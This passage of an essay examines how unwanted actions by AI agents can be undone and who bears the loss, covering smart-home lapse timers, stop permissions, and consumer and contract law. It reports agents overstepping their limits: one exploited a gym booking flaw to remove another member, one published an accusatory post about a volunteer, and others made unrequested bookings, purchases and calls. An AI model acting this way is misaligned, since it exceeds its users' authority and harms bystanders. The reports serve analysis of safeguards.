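| Never, over 48 hours | No confirmation needed | 2.3 | −20.8 |

A system that is 95% sure does best when its actions lapse after roughly 6 to 12 hours, while one that is 80% sure should use a shorter limit. In both cases, some limit is much better than none. The table exaggerates the advantage, because most families would eventually notice a cold house. It also doesn't count the interruption when the system asks for confirmation.

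A lapse protects people only if its timer runs on the thermostat or the hub, so that it still works if the agent crashes. The agent must also be unable to confirm its own action, since it would rely on the same calendar entry that caused the original mistake.

Some effects can't lapse without help from other people. The delivery can return to Saturday only if the shop has held the slot. The agent can at least put a time limit in its message to the neighbour: "The family seems to be away this evening. Please don't assume so tomorrow unless you hear from me again." This wording is clumsy and still reveals too much if the neighbour is the wrong person to tell, but it doesn't imply that the family is away all weekend.

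Letting an effect lapse can also do harm. If an agent shuts off the water after detecting a leak, restoring the supply six hours later floods the house. An agent that turns the heating up to stop pipes freezing should not turn it back down overnight, and one that turns off a forgotten hob should never turn it back on. In these cases the earlier state is the dangerous one, so the designer should decide which state is safer if nobody responds, and let an effect lapse only when the earlier state is safer. If neither state is safe for long, as when the heating is off in a house with a frail resident who may or may not be home, the system needs to contact a person instead of waiting.

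A lapse is an unrequested change too, so the family should get a notice of it. Otherwise someone who saw that the heating was off on Friday might return on Sunday to find it had been running all weekend.

### Turning the heating back up

People often object without addressing the system. For example, a parent in a cold kitchen turns the dial up to 20. This counters what the system did, so it is an objection even if the parent thinks of it only as turning up the heating.

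The system should first leave the dial where the parent put it. Many programmable thermostats instead keep a manual change only until the next scheduled setting, which then overrides the resident's objection.

Turning the dial by hand is also evidence that the family is home. The home agent had put the odds that they were away at 32 to 1. If somebody is 320 times as likely to turn the dial when the family is home as when they are away, the odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The agent should now reconsider everything it based on the house being empty, including the groceries and the message. A change made through a phone app would be much weaker evidence, because the parent could make it from the lake house.

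What the agent should learn for next time is less obvious. The parent might have been home unexpectedly, might have felt ill, or might dislike automatic heating altogether. Incident reports suggest one risk is that some systems repeat what people have rejected. Wang and colleagues describe a false and defamatory result about a journalist that disappeared from Microsoft's Copilot for only three days. They also describe users of the companion chatbot Replika who kept receiving sexual advances after explicitly rejecting them.

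Other systems give in too easily. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business run by Anthropic's Claude talked it into lower prices and free goods until the business went broke. Each concession may have seemed reasonable on its own. A home agent that turned every adjustment of the dial into a permanent rule could similarly end up unable to manage the heating.

It is safer to handle undoing an action separately from setting a lasting rule. The agent restores the setting at once, leaves that device alone for the rest of the day, and later asks one question, such as "Should I ask before turning the heating down at weekends?" If nobody answers, it should ask before doing the same thing again, because a reversal is good reason to doubt its judgement but doesn't show what the family would prefer. If someone reverses the same kind of action twice, the agent should stop doing it without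 consent.

### Who can give the command

Requiring people to prove who they are would protect the system's settings, but a visiting grandmother without an account couldn't turn up the heating, even if she were the only person in a cold room. But if anyone within earshot could change anything, a guest could cancel the grocery order, or a burglar could turn off the alarm by shouting through the letterbox.

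Permissions in group chats can easily leave some people unable to stop an AI agent. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, operators of its Hermes agent can divide people into administrators, who get every command, and regular users, who get only those the operator lists. Regular users always have /help and /whoami, but they can't halt the agent unless the operator gives them a stop command.

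More people should be able to stop an action than to start or change one. Anyone in the room should be able to pause an ordinary device and restore light, warmth or quiet. Only people the household has authorised should be able to have the agent spend money, write to others, set lasting rules or turn off protective equipment such as an alarm. When two family members want different temperatures, the agent should not simply obey whoever spoke last.

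Some people who are allowed to object have no way to do so. A thermostat that displays "Away, 15°" doesn't help a blind resident, though a dial with raised markings might. A resident who can't speak needs a button or a text message. Someone in bed who can't reach the wall needs speech, a wearable button or a person to call. Peng and colleagues' Morae addressed a related problem by presenting choices through a screen reader.

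An operator should check that each home has at least two ways to reverse every important action, and that these require different abilities, so that a person who can't use one can use the other. The system also has to confirm the reversal in a form the person can perceive. If it only says "Heating restored" aloud, a deaf resident has to wait to find out whether it worked. People who need longer to respond should have more time to undo an action.

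### Friday evening with no app open

With these in place, the family could repair most of the damage without opening an app. At 8:15 on Friday evening, a parent finds the kitchen cold and turns the dial to 20. The thermostat switches to the new setting and signals to the hub that somebody turned it by hand. The hub pauses everything else the agent had planned for an empty house. It then searches its record for actions based on the same inference and finds the delivery and the message to the neighbour.

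The system then texts both parents: "The heating dial suggests you're home. I had moved Saturday's groceries to Tuesday and told your neighbour the house was empty. Reply 1 to restore the groceries, 2 to correct the message, or 3 for both." One parent replies 3. The system checks with the shop, books the Saturday slot before giving up the Tuesday one, and restores the reminder that depended on the Saturday delivery. If the Saturday slot has gone, it sends the shop's phone number. It also tells the neighbour, in a thread that includes the parents, that the family is at home and the earlier message was a mistake.

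If the grandmother had turned the dial, the room would have warmed up in the same way, and the text would still have gone to the parents. If nobody had touched the dial, the heating would have returned to its schedule at 12:40 am, six hours after the agent turned it down. That return to schedule would not have restored the groceries, so the text announcing it should mention them too. The family would have had until the shop's deadline to reply.

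On Saturday, after breakfast, the agent asks whether it should ignore the grandmother's trips when working out who is home. The parent says yes aloud, and the agent repeats the new rule so that the parent can correct it. Only the neighbour's part remains uncertain, because the correction can't undo anything the neighbour did before reading it.

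## When other people have relied on the action

The family can turn the heating back up without affecting anyone else. Getting Saturday's delivery back is harder if the shop has given the slot to another customer, who has planned the morning around it. Taking the slot back would disrupt that customer's plans without asking them, as the agent did to the family.

People shouldn't have to accept something they never wanted, but others should be able to rely on what appears to be an agreement. Which of these conflicting principles should prevail depends largely on what those others have done in the meantime.

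### A gym waiting list and two restaurant tables

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes an Australian named Andrew who used an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the top of the list, then told Andrew that he was now third. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't. The person would have to rejoin the list, presumably at the bottom.

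Andrew and the person his agent removed both wanted the place restored, and only the software prevented it. The gym's staff could perhaps have restored it by hand, but only until somebody else accepted the spot. After that, giving it back to the removed member would mean turning away a person who did nothing wrong. The gym would do better to add a spot or put the removed member first in line for the next class. Andrew had the agent email the booking software's provider about the flaw, which could protect other members but didn't restore anyone's place.

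The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions, particularly when other users may be affected. But booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The risk came from what the booking system let the agent do, which Andrew could not have known.

Annica Benning had asked Instinct to handle her dinner reservations in New York, and it made a booking she didn't want. Mint reports that she had the agent cancel it and ask the restaurant not to charge the no-show fee, and the restaurant agreed. Jason Yeh, an investor, had asked the same agent just to find open reservations, but it booked one and he faced a $200 cancellation fee, according to Vogel (2026) in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*.

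Yeh had the stronger complaint, since Benning had at least delegated her reservations. But the restaurant can't see what either of them told the agent, and it loses the same amount from an empty table in both cases. Its expected loss depends on when it finds out. Suppose a table for two earns it $80. With a week's notice, it has a 95% chance of filling the table again, so its expected loss is $4. On the night, the chance is only 20%, and the expected loss is $64. An early cancellation should therefore usually be free, whoever was at fault.

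Usman made a wasted trip to collect Robb's keyboard and had no cancellation fee to compensate him. According to Business Today, Muse's apology included an offer to complete the sale another day. Usman could then have got the keyboard, but he would still have lost his evening. Muse also made this offer, like the original commitment, without Robb's approval.

### When an agent's deal binds its user

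Courts have long had to decide when human assistants can commit the people they work for. An assistant has actual authority to do what the employer has allowed. An assistant has apparent authority when something the employer said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the employer has allowed the action. For example, a shop owner might introduce someone to a supplier as her buyer, but privately tell the buyer never to spend more than $100. If the buyer orders $150 of stock, the supplier can usually hold the owner to the order, because the supplier had no way to know about the limit.

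AI systems are not legal persons, so courts can't simply treat them as agents in this sense. Most legislation treats them as tools, and the question is then whose action it was, which lawyers call attribution. Apparent authority is still a useful guide to what the other side could reasonably believe. Robb had connected Muse to his account, and Usman, who thought he was writing to Robb, had no reason to question anyone's authority.

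Businesses already have trouble avoiding responsibility for what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. It is less obvious that consumers should bear the same responsibility, because the airline could decide what its chatbot told customers, while Benning could not see or change the rule that apparently limited Instinct's approval links to credit cards.

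Some lawyers would look more closely at what the user asked for. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm show too little intent to support a contractual promise. On that view, "handle my dinner reservations" might not commit Benning to a particular table. This would be hard on the restaurant, which would take the booking without knowing whether the customer's instructions were clear enough to make it binding.

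### One bikini under three sets of rules

Benning's other mishap is a good test of the written rules. By her account, she asked only to see some alternatives, and Instinct bought a bikini.

Most American states have enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat software as the tool of whoever uses it. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no human on either side looked at it, so the starting point is that Benning bought the bikini.

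Section 10 has an exception that lets an individual escape the effect of an error they made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The Arizona Legislature enacted this exception in *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. The individual must promptly report the error, follow the other side's reasonable instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. The rule suits someone who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's order form that has no confirmation page.

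The exception doesn't fit Benning's case well, because her own software made the error. She could argue that if the agent is her tool, its errors are hers too, so the exception should cover them. But most online shops show the order before taking payment, so the shop would reply that its checkout gave the agent a chance to correct the error, and she would probably lose. She could also turn to the general law of mistake, but a mistake that the shop had no reason to notice is usually not enough.

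The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2024), took a different approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an action by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Benning might say that she used Instinct to look at swimsuits, not to buy one. But under UNCITRAL's official guide, the user need not have known about each operation, and the relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. Apart from control, those factors mostly point to her.

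Article 8, which countries may leave out, is more promising. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Benning may satisfy the first condition, since Instinct had sent her an approval link and she hadn't used it. She fails the second, because the shop saw only an ordinary order from a returning customer.

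In May 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, published the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which are also only a proposal. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let consumers confirm actions, object to them, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of an action to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The summary of Article 22 does not include a requirement that the shop should have noticed, so this is Benning's best chance of getting out of the purchase.

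The three sets of rules give different results as the facts change:

| What happened | Uniform Act, section 10 | UNCITRAL, Article 8 | European Law Institute, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys one bikini when asked only to show some | She probably has to pay | She has to pay, because the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake | She probably doesn't have to pay |
| The agent buys 400 bikinis | She would rely on the general law of mistake | She probably doesn't have to pay, because the shop should have suspected a mistake | She probably doesn't have to pay |
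| She taps "buy" by accident, with no chance to correct it | She can cancel if she acts promptly and returns it | Not covered, because a person made the error | Not covered, because no assistant acted |

People mostly agree about the order for 400 bikinis, but they disagree about the order for one, where both the user and the shop behaved reasonably. UNCITRAL's rule leaves the loss with the user, while the European Law Institute's moves it to the shop, at least at first. At the institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether putting the loss on the shop was fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably.

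A lot also depends on what counts as unexpected. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for contracts between businesses, offers three definitions, which could easily give opposite answers about the bikini. Under the first, an outcome is unexpected only when it falls outside the uses that the contract with the shop allows. Shops allow purchases, so the purchase was expected. Under the second, the test is what both parties could reasonably expect from such a system, and the answer is unclear. Under the third, the test is whether the action departed from the user's own objectives. The purchase plainly did, but the shop has no way to find out what those objectives were.

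### Returns, card disputes and unauthorised payments

Returning the bikini would avoid the argument. The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive* (2011) generally gives people who buy goods online from a business 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, an amendment has also required businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there, such as a button marked "withdraw from contract here", and to acknowledge each withdrawal. An EU customer can use this button even if the agent that bought the goods has stopped working.

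An EU customer in Benning's position could therefore get a refund without proving anything about the agent, although she might have to pay for return postage and could lose the right by breaking a hygiene seal. EU law already makes online shops take goods back from customers who change their minds. Asking them to do the same after an agent's mistake adds little burden, unless agents start making far more mistakes than people do.

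But the right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, or catering and leisure services booked for a particular date, so it would not help much with groceries or restaurant bookings. It also doesn't apply to private sales like Robb's. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases, so Benning had to hope the shop's own policy allowed a return.

If the agent paid by card, the user can ask the bank to take the money back from the seller. This works well when goods never arrive or aren't as described. If the agent bought a bikini and it arrives as ordered, neither ground applies, so the user would have to claim that the payment was unauthorised.

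In American law, that claim is weak. Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gained nothing from it. For debit cards and bank transfers, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. An agent that holds the user's card details may be treated as a tool, in which case the user made the payment, or as something more like another person, to whom the user gave access.

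EU payment law is somewhat more favourable to users. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, and a record that the card was used doesn't necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The user would still need to show that a general permission to shop was not consent to this payment. These card and bank rules probably wouldn't have helped Benning, because the agent had spent store credit.

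Payment companies have started to record consent in more detail. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with partners including Mastercard and American Express, uses digitally signed "mandates". If the user is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If not, they sign conditions beforehand, such as an item and a maximum price, and the agent shops within those conditions. If the rules had required a signed basket, the missing signature would have supported Benning's account. A broad advance mandate, however, could count against a user much as "always allow" did against Robb.

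Banks and technology companies don't yet agree on these questions. Vogel describes reports from financial institutions in October 2026 that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts, including one that phoned a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, while the White House adviser David Sacks said that customers had shared their data willingly. Both could be right, because a customer may willingly hand over a password without agreeing to everything an agent then does with it.

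### People who never chose the system

Unlike shops and restaurants, which choose to deal with customers, other people may have no relationship with an agent until it does something that affects them. A parent in Texas used Muse to organise her son's 13th birthday party, and it treated two invited children with the same first name as one person, so only one appeared on the list of guests who were coming. The mother noticed and corrected the mistake, but the omitted child's parents would have had no reason to suspect a problem until the day of the party.

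Sometimes an agent does more serious harm to a stranger. Wang and colleagues describe an autonomous coding agent, built on OpenClaw, that submitted a contribution to a software project. After a volunteer rejected the contribution because it was AI-generated, the agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. The agent's user might be happy to delete the post, but that would not reach the people who have already read it. The volunteer would need a correction published where those readers are likely to see it.

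Members of a household often live with a system they don't control. In a 2019 study of 18 people living in shared smart homes, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. They also found that parents and children negotiated over how to use them. Most participants had pushed to get the devices, so the study probably under-reported complaints from everyone else.

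The study suggests that what looks like a family's agreement may only be the preference of whoever installed the system. If a father tells the home agent to save money and it turns the heating down, the grandmother in the spare room hasn't agreed to that, and she has little legal claim because her name isn't on the operator's contract. When one resident reverses a change that another wanted, the system should keep the room safe, tell both of them, and let them settle it, because it has no good basis for deciding whose wishes count for more.

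For patients, the danger is usually that other people will rely on what the system wrote. A doctor who uses ambient software may sign a drafted note that lists a drug the patient doesn't take, and the next doctor will rely on it. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had drafted from consultation transcripts. The clinicians judged that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, and that 44% of those were major errors, which could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, 30-sentence notes would average about one hallucinated sentence for every two or three notes. These were experimental drafts, so the rate in signed records depends on the software and on how carefully doctors review them. Some of the researchers worked for a company that makes this kind of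 software.

Federal health-privacy rules give American patients the right to ask for a correction in their records. The provider normally has 60 days to respond, can take 30 more, and may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. A patient who disagrees with a refusal can add a statement to the record. If the provider accepts the correction, it must also make reasonable efforts to tell people who it knows have the wrong information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient.

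That last duty would be worth copying elsewhere. If the home agent sends a mistaken message about an empty house, its operator should correct its own record and contact everyone the agent told. The patient's right may be hard to use, however. If the clinic has deleted the recording of the consultation, the patient may struggle to show that the note is wrong, and a doctor who sees 25 patients a day may not remember what this one said.

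### Who should bear the loss

German contract law offers a sensible compromise between the two principles. Someone who made a declaration by mistake can sometimes withdraw it, but under section 122 of the German Civil Code they must compensate the other side for what it lost by relying on the declaration. This compensation is capped at what the deal was worth to the other side, and they pay nothing if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake.

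Suppose Usman spent $12 on travel to buy a keyboard worth $50 for $15, so he expected to gain $35. Robb could call off the sale and pay him $12. If the trip had cost Usman $60, Robb would pay only $35. A German court might not accept an agent's misreading as the kind of mistake this rule covers, but the formula suits these cases because Robb doesn't have to sell and Usman is compensated for the wasted trip.

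It still seems unfair to make Robb pay for a commitment he says he never meant to make, so one proposal is that the operator should bear the loss. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists the allocation of risks to the operator among guiding principles for automated decisions, though legal texts don't always use "operator" for the company that supplies the system. Vogel asks companies to settle before launch who investigates an assistant's unauthorised actions and how users are compensated. The European Law Institute's rules also deal with suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let a shop recover what it loses when a consumer gets out of a purchase.

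The best argument for making the operator pay for mistakes is that it can prevent some that nobody else can. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 restaurant bookings, and 50 of them are unwanted and cost $100 each, a total of $5,000. Checking every booking against the user's calendar would cost ten cents each, or $1,000 in total, and prevent half of the mistakes. An operator that pays for mistakes saves $2,500 by spending $1,000, so it adds the check. If users and restaurants pay instead, the check only adds to the operator's costs. Instinct had access to Benning's plans, so it could have run a check like this.

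People might abuse the rule by blaming the agent when they had simply changed their minds. If 200 of those users did this, their claims would come to $20,000, four times the real losses. The operator should be able to refuse a claim when its records show that the user clearly approved the booking. But it should not be able to rely on a permission as vague as Robb's, because the operator chose the wording. Users should also bear any extra loss they cause by waiting to report a mistake they know about, since the restaurant might have filled the table if it had known sooner.

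Tang suggested that some of the institute's liability rules could be too burdensome for suppliers and discourage innovation. Operators would pass on some of the expense. In the example, though, $5,000 spread over 10,000 bookings is 50 cents per booking. Users and restaurants already pay that $5,000, but it now falls on a few unlucky people at $100 each. The objection is more serious for harms without a natural limit, such as a burglary after a message reveals that a house is empty. A small company might then need insurance or a cap on its liability.

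Compensation is harder when there is no company to pay it. Andrew seems to have run OpenClaw himself, which made him both the user and the operator. California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Its wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so a user in Andrew's position might not be able to make that argument either. It seems fair that people who give their own agent access to a shared booking system should be responsible for what it does there. The provider of the booking software might owe something too, since it let any user cancel anyone's reservation. But the person who was first on the waiting list mainly wanted to go to the class, and neither Andrew nor the provider could arrange that once the class was over.
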